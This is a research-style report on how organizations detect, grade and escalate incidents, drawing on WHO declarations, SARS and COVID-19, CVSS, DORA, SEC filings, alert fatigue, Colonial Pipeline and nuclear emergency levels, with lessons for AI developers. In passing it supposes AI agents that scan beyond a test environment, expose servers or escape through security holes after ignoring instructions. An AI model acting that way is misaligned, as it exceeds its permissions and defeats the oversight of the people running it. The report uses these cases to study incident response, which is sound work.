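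Wuhan's health authorities told the public about 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, later identified as COVID-19, on December 31, 2019. WHO's expert committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020. China then had 557 confirmed cases, a few other countries had found infected travelers, and officials had just confirmed that the virus passed between people. The committee split almost evenly, and WHO did not declare an emergency. WHO declared one on January 30, when China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases in total. An independent panel argued in 2021 that the evidence had already justified a declaration on January 22.

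The extra week probably did less harm than what followed, because many governments did little in February even after the declaration.

### Whether criticism of one decision shaped the next

Criticism of WHO's response to one outbreak may have shaped its response to the next. In this account, critics attacked WHO for overreacting in 2009, so it hesitated over Ebola in 2014, was attacked for that, and moved faster the next time. Some of these links are supported by evidence, and others are conjecture.

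The best-supported example of a past outbreak shaping a later response is the influence of the 1976 swine flu on the US response in 2009. US health officials in 2009 said openly that making a vaccine and giving it to people were separate decisions, as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended. They had learned to take the lower-risk step of making a vaccine early and to keep vaccination in reserve, rather than simply becoming more or less cautious.

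The link from 2009 to 2014 is weaker. In 2015, the Associated Press published internal WHO messages from June 2014 in which staff argued against declaring an emergency. They worried that the affected countries would see a declaration as hostile, and that it would damage those countries' economies and could disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had also cut its outbreak budget by about half. Many commentators have suggested that staff feared another accusation of exaggeration. This is plausible, but neither the messages nor the budget cut proves it, and the reasons staff recorded would have applied without the 2009 controversy.

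WHO's decisions after 2014 don't fit the pendulum pattern well. In February 2016, it quickly declared an emergency over birth defects in Brazil, before scientists had established that the Zika virus caused them. But when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, its expert committee advised against a declaration three times. Some members thought a declaration would add little to the response already under way and might lead neighboring countries to close their borders. WHO declared an emergency only in July 2019, after more than 1,600 deaths.

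WHO moved much faster in 2026, when another form of Ebola, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, appeared in the DRC and Uganda. By May 16, officials in the Congolese province of Ituri had recorded eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak in Central Africa Declared a 'Public Health Emergency'* (2026). The next day, WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). He was the first director-general to declare an international emergency before convening the expert committee, citing the need for urgent action (remarks published by WHO, 2026). Earlier criticism may have influenced him, but he did not say so.

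The declaration was early only relative to when officials recognized the outbreak. By August 16, the DRC had 5,021 confirmed cases, and the daily count was growing faster than at the same stage in West Africa in 2014. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) quotes Tedros as saying that the epidemic "had a big head start". There were already 80 suspected deaths on the day of the declaration, so the worst delay had probably come before anyone had identified an event to assess. An AI developer that rehearses fast escalation could have the same problem if its monitors take weeks to detect an incident.

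After Ebola in 2014, the independent panel proposed an intermediate level of alert so that WHO would not have to choose between declaring an emergency and issuing no alert. The COVID-19 committee also asked for one on January 23, 2020, after its members had failed to agree. The 2024 amendments did not include an intermediate level and instead added one above the emergency. The higher level may help mobilize governments in a severe pandemic, but it does not help a divided committee in the first week.

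### Did countries with SARS experience act sooner?

COVID-19 is a better test of the effect of inexperience than a single organization's decisions, which are too few and involve different diseases. Every country faced the same virus within a few months, and only some had been through SARS. If the earlier prediction about inexperienced organizations is right, countries that had not been through SARS should have reacted later.

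Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 178 countries and territories, excluding mainland China. They first examined Google searches from January 20 to 31, 2020, when most of these places had no COVID-19 cases. Google scores a search term's popularity in each region from 0 to 100, and "coronavirus" averaged about 9. The score was about 19 points higher in places where people had died of SARS in 2003 than elsewhere, after adjusting for wealth, population, COVID-19 cases, trade with China and continent. People in countries without SARS experience started paying attention in March.

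The researchers then examined how fast 142 governments introduced six kinds of restriction. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors change the daily chance that a government adopts a measure it has not yet adopted. They followed each country from the day of its first confirmed case until the strictest form of the measure took effect. They allowed the effect of rising case numbers to differ in countries with SARS deaths. Converting the model's coefficients gives the approximate increase in the daily chance of adopting each measure when confirmed cases double.

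| Strictest form of the measure | No SARS deaths | SARS deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Closing schools | 52% | 153% |
| Closing workplaces | 26% | 152% |
| Canceling public events | 66% | 105% |
| Restricting gatherings | 11% | 40% |
| Restricting domestic travel | 32% | 103% |
| Restricting international travel | 15% | 70% |

Governments of countries with past SARS deaths were more sensitive to growing case numbers for every measure. The difference was smaller for most measures when Ru and colleagues compared countries with and without SARS cases instead of deaths, which suggests that a severe outbreak affects later responses more than a mild one. In the version published in 2021, they also found that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with social distancing rules.

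The table measures how strongly governments responded to rising cases, which is not quite the same as how early they acted. A government could be less willing to close schools at first, then react strongly as cases grow. The researchers allowed for a separate effect of SARS deaths at low case numbers but left it out of their main results, so the table alone doesn't show which governments acted first. Counting only the strictest measures also leaves out testing, contact tracing and airport health checks, which several Asian governments used instead of closures.

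A bigger limitation is that only ten places outside mainland China had SARS deaths. Ru and colleagues repeated the analysis without Asia to rule out the explanation that Asian countries were simply closer to the outbreak, and they found the same pattern. But the only places outside Asia with SARS deaths were Canada, with 44, and France and South Africa, with one each, so the evidence on SARS deaths outside Asia comes largely from Canada.

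A study of outcomes points the same way. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) related weekly cases and deaths in 99 countries during 2020 to about 20 national characteristics that predated the pandemic, using a separate regression for each week and averaging the results. Countries with more SARS cases in 2003 did better, with roughly 30% fewer weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths for an increase of one standard deviation in the study's measure of SARS experience. SARS experience was also the third most important factor in explaining differences in case numbers, after population and international tourism.

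Chang and colleagues describe these relationships as correlations. Their statistical test is easier to pass than it looks, because it treats each week's results as separate evidence even though a country that was doing well in June was usually still doing well in July. They did not control for region, so the apparent effect of SARS experience may partly reflect something else that East Asian countries have in common. The study also cannot show that experience worked through a faster response, because they deliberately left out what governments did.

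Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Effective COVID-19 Control*, measured the speed of responses in Asia more directly. They scored the strictness of 18 kinds of measure and gave each more weight the fewer confirmed cases there had been the day before. A measure counted in full if there were no cases, half at 50 and not at all at 100 or more. Hong Kong scored 62.4, Taiwan 55.9, Vietnam 53.9 and Singapore 50.1. All four had SARS deaths in 2003. Japan, which had no SARS outbreak, scored 42.4.

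Mainland China, which had by far the most SARS cases, scored 4.2, partly because of how the index works. The other governments could watch an outbreak abroad and prepare, whereas China had to discover the disease first and had passed 100 cases before most of its measures began. The comparison also has no real control group, because the researchers chose places with good or distinctive responses and previous experience of epidemics. Several experienced governments acted early, but the comparison can't show how many inexperienced ones did too.

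### Experience without success, and success without experience

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why were some countries more successful than others*, looked for combinations of conditions instead of average effects. They sorted 80 countries by years of life lost to COVID-19 up to January 6, 2021, and by five conditions: late response, past epidemic experience, old population, dense population and high income. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which tests whether a condition is present in nearly all cases with a given outcome (necessary) and which combinations reliably come with that outcome (sufficient).

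None of the five conditions was necessary for either high or low losses. Past experience was part of some combinations of conditions that led to high losses and others that led to low losses. Britain, Spain and Argentina had experience and high losses, Cuba and Romania had experience and low losses, and Japan and Croatia had low losses without experience. A quick response helped whether or not a country had been through an epidemic before. In an ordinary regression on the same data, experience was associated with higher losses.

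The definition of experience explains much of the apparent contradiction with the SARS studies. Chen, Liu and colleagues counted a country as experienced if it had recorded SARS, MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), Zika or Ebola, and 58% of their countries qualified. MERS is related to SARS, but mosquitoes spread Zika. Britain had four SARS cases and no deaths, so it had much less to learn from than Hong Kong, where SARS killed almost 300 people. A few imported cases that doctors contain easily may even reassure a country, as a near miss can. The study is therefore good evidence that having had some epidemic is not enough, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a severe and similar one.

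New Zealand shows that a country can do well without such an experience. It had one probable SARS case, but locked down early and had recorded only 25 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. It is also a remote group of islands with a small population, and it had seen the epidemics in China and Italy before it had to decide how to respond.

### Memory, laws and laboratories

If SARS did make governments faster, it may have been because officials remembered 2003 and were more worried. They may also have had laws, laboratories and command centers set up after SARS, which would have worked just as well for officials too young to remember it. The distinction matters to an organization with no incident history because it can copy procedures that others developed after an incident, even though it doesn't share their memory of it.

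China's two outbreaks show how much can change after a disaster. In *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) counted the days from the first known case to each step of the response.

| Step | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First public announcement | 86 days | 23 days |
| Notice to WHO | 87 days | 26 days |
| Rapid laboratory test | 151 days | 27 days |
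| National guidelines for diagnosis and treatment | 149 days | 38 days |
| Nationwide mandatory reporting | 143 days | 43 days |

China issued emergency regulations in May 2003, while SARS was still spreading, and rules for reporting outbreaks that November. In 2006 it introduced a scale with four levels of public health emergency, and health officials used it in January 2020 to raise their response in two steps. Li and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these changes. But technology had also advanced enough for scientists to identify a virus and design a test for it within days, which alone would have shortened several of the intervals.

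The procedures also did not remove the incentive to keep quiet. On December 30, 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, and a few days later the police reprimanded him for spreading rumors. He recognized the danger because of SARS, but local authorities who had been through the same epidemic suppressed his warning. A paper by Li et al. praises China's response overall but acknowledges an initial delay.

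South Korea is a clearer case of preparation that outlasted the emergency. In 2015, a traveler brought MERS into the country, hospitals were slow to test patients, and 38 people died. The government then created a procedure for approving new tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020, it approved its first COVID-19 test about two weeks after finding the country's first case. The procedure explains this speed better than worry does, although officials might not have used it so promptly if they had forgotten why it existed.

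Preparations can also lapse. Ontario, the Canadian province that SARS hit hardest, stockpiled about 55 million protective masks afterwards and then let most of them expire. Flood insurance declines in a similar way after a flood. But Ru and colleagues found from searches that some public memory of SARS lasted 17 years, much longer than a flood's effect on insurance. Deaths from an unfamiliar disease may be harder to forget than water damage, or later scares over bird flu and MERS may have reminded people of SARS.

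None of these studies separates the effect of remembering SARS from the effect of institutions, or either of them from the effects of geography and general government competence. Singapore and Taiwan were already well run, close to China and accustomed to masks before COVID-19. A convincing test would need countries that adopted the same laws without having had SARS, and countries that had SARS but changed nothing. Only ten places had SARS deaths, which is too few for such a comparison.

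Based on these studies, a severe outbreak probably makes a government respond faster to a similar one years later, but the size of the effect is uncertain. This fits the prediction that organizations that have never had a serious incident tend to escalate late. The studies do not show that experienced governments were better calibrated, because none of them counted those governments' false alarms.

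### Britain's plan for influenza

An organization can also prepare carefully for the wrong event. Britain ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks it faced, and its plans allowed for hundreds of thousands of deaths. But its 2017 public risk register estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might cause up to 100 deaths.

The British government published its pandemic strategy in 2011, after the 2009 swine flu pandemic killed 457 people in Britain. Officials assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so they planned mainly to treat the sick and keep services running. This is reasonable for influenza, because people infect one another within two or three days, too quickly for contact tracers to keep up. But health workers had ended the SARS epidemic by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The officials mentioned that they could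 adapt the strategy to a disease like SARS, but did not work out how.

On March 12, 2020, Britain stopped trying to test and trace every suspected case, and eleven days later it went into a lockdown that its pandemic strategy had not included. The country's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and virtually abandoned its strategy when the real one arrived. The inquiry also criticized the government for not acting on the lessons of its pandemic exercises.

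The inquiry's findings establish that the plan was too narrow, but it is less certain that the events of 2009 made it so. British planners had concentrated on influenza long before then, with good reason, because it had caused every respiratory pandemic of the previous century. A mild pandemic may have strengthened their confidence in this approach, but a severe one might have done so even more. A shortage of laboratory capacity also contributed to the decision to stop tracing, and a better plan would have eased that shortage only if somebody had paid for the laboratories years earlier.

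The DRC may be having a similar difficulty with Ebola, which it has fought more often than any other country. Most of its outbreaks involved the Zaire virus, which has a licensed vaccine. The current one involves Bundibugyo, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. The health minister, Roger Kamba, told Xinhua that the response had been very rapid but that the early symptoms are less distinctive, so infected people may stay in their communities longer before seeking care. The virus had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by November 17, 2026, according to WHO. WHO's updated recommendations that month called for better security as well as faster research, so unfamiliar symptoms explain at most part of the difficulty.

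## Cybersecurity: how consistently organizations rate and disclose incidents

Severe epidemics are too rare to show whether officials rate them consistently. Computer security offers far more cases, because organizations grade thousands of flaws and incidents every year, most of them minor. Many use written scales with detailed instructions, so if such scales can produce consistent ratings anywhere, they should do so in this field.

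### Scoring one flaw

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the best-known scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) from 0 to 10. A rater answers eight questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

One of FIRST's worked examples is an old flaw in Adobe Acrobat that let attackers run their own code on the computer of anyone who opened a specially prepared PDF file. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the answers are:

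| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack come from? | A file on the same computer | 0.55 |
| Does it need conditions the attacker cannot control? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account or other privileges? | No | 0.85 |
| Does another person have to do something? | Yes, open the file | 0.62 |
| Does the damage cross into systems under separate security control ("scope")? | No | Selects the formula |
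| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker make unavailable? | High | 0.56 |

The first four values measure how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83. The last three measure the damage: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, where 0.44 is 1 − 0.56. The total is 7.71, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical", so this flaw is rated high.

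Two of the answers are easy to dispute. PDF files often arrive by email, so a rater might count the attack as coming over the network, which raises the score to 8.8. If the rater also thinks the damage crosses a security boundary, the score rises to 9.6, which makes the rating critical.

### Raters who disagree with one another and with themselves

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each, from a set of eight that included the Acrobat flaw. About 40% of those who rated the Acrobat flaw said the attack came over the network, contrary to FIRST's guidance. Raters split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws where the researchers examined it, and their agreement was barely better than chance. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people about scope, "you get 10 coin tosses".

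Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. Sixty-eight percent of them put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed band, 27 upward and 24 downward. Most of the change looks like noise, because the raters had not become generally stricter or more lenient.

This kind of noise matters more to an organization that has to grade a single alarming event than to a company that repairs thousands of flaws a year, where some of the errors cancel out. If the engineer who saw the scan had used a scale this unreliable, her grade might have depended on the day she saw it.

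The study probably overstates how much raters disagree on an average flaw. The researchers chose questions that experts had already called difficult, although they applied them to very common types of flaw. The second-round participants were also volunteers. The study tested whether raters agreed with one another and with the documentation. It did not test whether high scores went to the flaws that later did the most damage, so even perfect agreement would not show that the raters were well calibrated.

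People who had used CVSS for many years answered no more accurately than newer users, and the personal factors in the study together explained about 12% of the differences in accuracy. Raters who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more in the scale than in its users. In version 4.0, published in November 2023, FIRST replaced the scope question with separate questions about damage to the flawed system and to other systems.

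Some raters decide on a score first and then choose answers that produce it. One participant thought a minor weakness deserved a low score, so he answered that an attacker would need physical access, though he knew this answer was arbitrary. He may have been right about the weakness, but anyone who reads the score later will assume it came from the eight questions rather than from his overall impression.

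CVSS measures the severity of a flaw, so even a perfectly consistent score would not grade an incident. FIRST warns against using CVSS to measure risk, which also depends on matters such as financial losses and danger to people. The base score is the same whether nobody knows about the flaw or criminals are already using it, and whether the affected computer is empty or runs a hospital's pharmacy. Optional scores can adjust for such differences, but only 55% of participants used them at work. In the example of the scanning agent, the flaw in the test environment would have had the same base score the day before the agent found it. The severity of the incident depended on the server it exposed and on how far the agent had got.

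### Europe's numerical thresholds

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, classifies an incident as "major" if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of the six criteria below. A successful malicious intrusion into such a service that could lead to data losses is major whether or not it meets two of the criteria. The European Commission set the thresholds in a 2024 regulation.

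| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of normal daily transactions |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical service |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Data | Losses that harm the firm's business objectives or its compliance with the law |
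| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, or a likely loss of clients or breach of regulations |

The first criterion also covers effects on other financial firms and on especially important clients.

Two employees who read the same log should agree on whether a service was down for more than two hours, which is much easier than agreeing on whether a risk is "significant". Getting the figures in time is harder, because a firm has to notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

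DORA also requires most firms to treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria. Suppose a bank has a million app users, and a software fault locks out 60,000 of them for 90 minutes in March and a different 60,000 for 90 minutes in May. Neither failure passes a threshold on its own, but together they affect 120,000 clients for three hours, which passes two thresholds. Firms must check for such patterns every month.

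An AI developer could adopt this rule without knowing its own base rate. The evidence on inexperience suggests that staff will tend to find a separate harmless explanation for each precursor, and a monthly search for shared causes would make that harder. Somebody still has to recognize the shared cause, which is easy when two agents escape through the same security hole but not when they escape through different ones because both ignored an instruction.

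### What firms reported in 2025

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in the first year, or 0.18 per firm covered by the law, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Most did little damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and only 30 incidents affected more than a million transactions. Half of the reports listed costs of less than €1,000 or none, although the authorities suspect some firms forgot to count staff time. Cyberattacks and other security incidents made up 10% of the total, and half of all incidents involved a system failure.

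DORA's "major" label is a poor measure of how much harm an incident did, because its thresholds also capture mild incidents. If a lender with 500 customers in two countries loses its payment service for three hours, it passes the thresholds for clients, duration and geography. Early detection and good responses may have limited the damage in some incidents, as the authorities suggest, but the thresholds would produce many mild "major" incidents anyway. DORA's designers may have wanted firms to report mild incidents, since a regulator that hears about many small failures is less likely to miss a large one.

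The total also overstates the number of separate failures, because each firm affected by an event files its own report. In February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped the euro area's main payment system for about ten hours, and the number of reports jumped that month.

The European Supervisory Authorities did not estimate how many incidents firms misclassified, but they found signs of several reporting problems. One firm that handles market data had long applied the criteria differently from everyone else, which inflated the count for its whole sector. Banks may have failed to label many payment failures as such, and some firms entered dates where the form asked for sums of money. The authorities also left out about 15% of notified incidents because no final report had arrived by February 2026, and some of those may turn out not to be major. These problems are partly due to the system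 being new, and the authorities planned to introduce automatic checks in 2026. Numerical thresholds have made the rule clearer, but the first year's data can't show whether different firms would grade the same incident alike.

### What American companies call material

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, sets no numerical threshold for which cybersecurity incidents companies must disclose. Since December 2023, a listed company has had to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies disclose these incidents under Item 1.05 of a public form, the 8-K, and can use Item 8.01 for other events they choose to announce.

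At first, many companies used Item 1.05 of Form 8-K for incidents they had not judged material. *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise, counted 11 filers and found they were disclosing incidents faster than they could analyze the financial effects. On May 21, 2024, a senior SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) gives the figures before and after this guidance.

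| | Before the guidance | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, reported a material impact in the first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 in 2024 | 6 | 28 |

The share of Item 1.05 filers that immediately reported a material impact rose from 12% to 56%. The sample is small, but the change was quick and in the direction the SEC wanted. Companies disclosed no fewer incidents, but they gave the doubtful ones a different label, which made the higher label more informative. An AI developer whose staff put every puzzling event at the top severity level could similarly add a separate category for events that nobody has graded yet.

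The guidance did not settle what "material" means. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen call and text records of nearly all its customers, but said it had not determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. It argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to report. SEC staff disagreed. Both positions are understandable, because a theft on that scale is important even if it costs AT&T little.

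Companies have continued to prefer the voluntary item, Item 8.01. By May 2026, 50 companies had filed under Item 8.01 and 29 under Item 1.05, with five using both, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's account of Debevoise's latest count.

This pattern could mean that most of the incidents were minor, or that companies avoid the word "material" when they can. The use of Item 8.01 doesn't show that an event was minor. Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, used a language model to label almost 293,000 filings on all subjects, and found that companies mainly used that item to report the kinds of event that moved share prices most. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) notes that companies made far fewer cybersecurity filings than one might expect given how common ransomware and other attacks had become.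 *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) found that share prices fell on average after Item 1.05 disclosures, which suggests that investors consider these incidents important. But share prices can't be used to detect important incidents that investors never hear about.

Sometimes the people who apply a threshold don't have the facts. In January 2021, the bank Flagstar announced that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that attackers had taken names, account numbers and Social Security numbers. The SEC found that Flagstar's procedures did not specify which factors to consider in judging materiality, who should make the judgment or how to record it. Flagstar paid a $3.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

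For AI incidents, companies' filings may be even less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, cites research showing that filings rarely mention specific AI incidents. It also reports that after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to list such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, so readers could learn less about any one company from the warnings.

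### Whether a breach improves the next response

If experience improves calibration, companies that have suffered a breach should handle the next one better. The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from firms that sell security products. In IBM's 2025 survey of companies that had suffered a breach, 49% planned to spend more on security afterwards, down from 63% a year earlier. IBM asked about plans rather than results and had no comparison group of companies without a breach.

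Studies show that companies change after cyberattacks, but not that they necessarily improve. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues reported in 2021 that after successful attacks, boards paid more attention to risk management and companies cut their chief executives' bonuses. In a 2014 study of US healthcare organizations, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that security investments before a breach were associated with fewer later failures than investments in response to one. Organizations that invest early may also be better run in other ways, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

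Responding to a breach can also do harm. Sung Choi, Johnson and Christoph Lehmann found in 2019 that hospitals took up to 2.7 minutes longer to give emergency patients an electrocardiogram in the years after a data breach. The 30-day death rate for heart attack patients rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspected that new security measures, such as stricter logins, slowed the staff down, but did not observe this directly. None of these studies timed how quickly organizations responded to a second breach, so whether experience makes them faster is still unknown.

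### What large numbers of alerts do to analysts

Vendors' surveys give the most dramatic figures on alert overload. Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks, surveyed 2,000 security analysts in 2023 and reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and that analysts ignored 67% of them. These are the analysts' own estimates, and Vectra has a commercial interest in large numbers. Ignoring an alert can also be sensible if the analyst has often seen the same alert and knows it is harmless.

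In an independent 2022 study of such alerts, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers and interviewed 21. They found that many alerts that analysts call false positives are correct detections of something harmless, such as an unusual but authorized action by a colleague. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts. The monitor would need information about what people in the organization are allowed to do. The engineer lacked the same information when she could not tell whether a colleague had given the agent a diagnostic tool.

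In a 2023 experiment, Lucas Layman and William Roden asked participants to sort simulated alerts into real and false ones. In one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other, 86% were. The group with more false alerts worked 40% more slowly, and its precision (the share of the alerts it labeled real that were real) was 47% lower. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many real attacks they caught.

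The loss of precision may be mostly arithmetic, for the reason given in the section on thresholds. An analyst who catches 80% of real attacks and wrongly accepts 30% of false alarms would have a precision of 73% in the first group and 30% in the second, while working just as carefully in both. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms take up time than that they make people careless. It was also too short to show the effect of months of night shifts.

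People can miss things because they are rare, even when nobody is overloaded. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage scans. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Real incidents will make up much less than 1% of what an AI developer's monitoring staff see.

The printing and communications company R.R. Donnelley was slow to respond to a real attack in late 2021. An outside contractor that screened the company's alerts passed on three that pointed to an intruder but held back at least 20 related ones. The SEC found that the employees who handled such alerts had too many other duties to spend enough time on them. The company began to respond in earnest almost a month later, after another firm with access to its network reported suspicious traffic. In 2024 it paid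 a penalty of about $2.1 million, again without admitting or denying the findings. Fewer alerts would not have solved the problem, since the company received only three and lacked people with time to investigate them.

### Colonial Pipeline's shutdown

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel that the US East Coast uses. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's business network. A supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 a.m. the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline, for the first time in its 57-year history. Drivers rushed to buy fuel, and thousands of gas stations ran out before the pipeline began to restart on May 12.

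Critics consider the shutdown an overreaction. The attackers had encrypted business computers, and investigators later found no evidence that they had reached the separate systems that control the pipeline. CNN reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that Colonial had shut the pipeline down partly because it could not bill its customers properly. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that the company did so to keep the attack from spreading to the control systems.

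The dispute should be judged on what the supervisor knew at 6 a.m., before anyone had the later finding, and on that evidence the order was reasonable. The supervisor knew that criminals were inside the company's network and might be able to reach equipment that moves fuel under pressure. Ruling that out would probably have taken days. A stop of a few hours would also have done little harm, since fuel terminals hold stocks.

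The decision to keep the pipeline closed for five days is harder to defend than the decision to close it. The closure did more harm each day as fuel stocks ran down, while each day without signs of an intruder in the control systems made the danger less likely. The closure may therefore have been justified on Friday morning but no longer justified by Monday. Colonial ran some sections by hand during those days, but it was not well prepared to run the whole line that way.

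In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed penalties of almost $1 million, alleging that Colonial had failed to plan properly for a manual restart and that this had worsened the shortages. With such a plan, the supervisor could have ordered the same halt and caused much less disruption for everyone else.

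## Drills as a substitute for experience

The usual argument for drills is that people find out what doesn't work while mistakes do little harm. If Colonial had rehearsed running its whole pipeline by hand, it would probably have discovered before an attack how badly prepared it was. For an organization with no incident history, drills can also supply the serious cases that its record lacks, along with the correct answers.

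Some laboratory evidence suggests that drills help people detect rare events. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for tools, people missed far more of them when tools were rare. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe's team gave people short bursts of practice in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. Afterwards, people missed fewer targets even though targets were rare again. Airports use a related method, projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. This keeps screeners alert and lets supervisors measure how many fake weapons they catch.

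Many exercises don't test whether players can judge how serious an event is. The organizer announces that an emergency is under way, and the players work out how to respond. Nuclear power is an exception, because plant staff have to grade the event themselves and the regulator records how well they do.

### From instrument readings to an emergency class

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, but the plant's staff did not declare an emergency until shortly before 7. NRC's *Emergency Classification* lists the four emergency classes that US plants now use, from least to most severe: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. According to Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*, an unusual event calls only for more awareness, while an alert calls for staffing the emergency centers in case conditions get worse.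 In a site area emergency, functions that the plant needs to control an accident have failed or probably will. In a general emergency, the reactor core is suffering serious damage or is about to, and radioactive material may escape.

Operators don't choose a class from their overall impression of the danger. Each plant has a written list of emergency action levels, which are observable conditions such as an instrument reading or a failed pump. Once a condition is met, the class follows. Most US plants adapt their lists from a scheme by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. For a loss of electrical power to the emergency equipment, the scheme works roughly like this:

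| Condition | Class |
|---|---|
| No outside power for 15 minutes | Unusual event |
| Only one source of power left for 15 minutes | Alert |
| No power from any source for 15 minutes | Site area emergency |
| No power from any source, and little prospect of restoring it in time to protect the core | General emergency |

Another part of the scheme is based on three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. Operators declare an alert if either of the first two is damaged or threatened, a site area emergency if any two barriers are lost or threatened, and a general emergency if two are lost and the third is lost or threatened.

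Counting barriers lets operators classify an accident that nobody foresaw, because the rule depends on which protections remain rather than on what went wrong. An AI developer could do the same. In the scanning agent example, the test environment had failed, but the monitors still worked and the agent had not yet got into another machine. The engineer could have graded the scan by counting the remaining safeguards, without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

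The rules also give staff 15 minutes from the first indications of an event to classify it and declare an emergency, according to the NRC. They then have another 15 minutes to notify the state and county, and must tell the NRC within an hour of the declaration. Local officials hear first because they may have to evacuate people. The first deadline is like the time limit on investigations in the section on thresholds, but it runs from when the indications appear, even if nobody has understood them yet.

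### How the NRC scores declarations

The NRC's main measure of this skill is the Drill/Exercise Performance indicator, the percentage of decisions that plant staff made both correctly and on time over two years. It covers classifications, notifications, and recommendations to local officials about evacuating or sheltering. A classification has to match the plant's action levels, so operators fail if they declare a class that is too high or too low. Plants must include decisions from real emergencies and from exercises that inspectors evaluate, and may add those from other drills that they formally assess. NRC guidance forbids plants from removing a decision because staff performed badly.

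According to NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the NRC first planned separate scores for classifications, notifications and recommendations. It combined them into one score because it estimated that a plant with one reactor would make only about 60 scored decisions a year, including about 25 classifications and five recommendations.

The combined score can hide a weakness in judging severity. A plant that makes 120 decisions over two years can get 12 wrong and still score 90%. If all 12 errors were among its 50 classifications, it would have classified only 76% of events correctly.

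When a nuclear plant's drill score is 90% or above, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves the plant to correct its own mistakes. Below 90% the NRC increases its oversight, and below 70% it gets involved in the corrections. It did not set a score below which a plant would have to shut down, because it had no way to connect a drill score to the risk of an accident.

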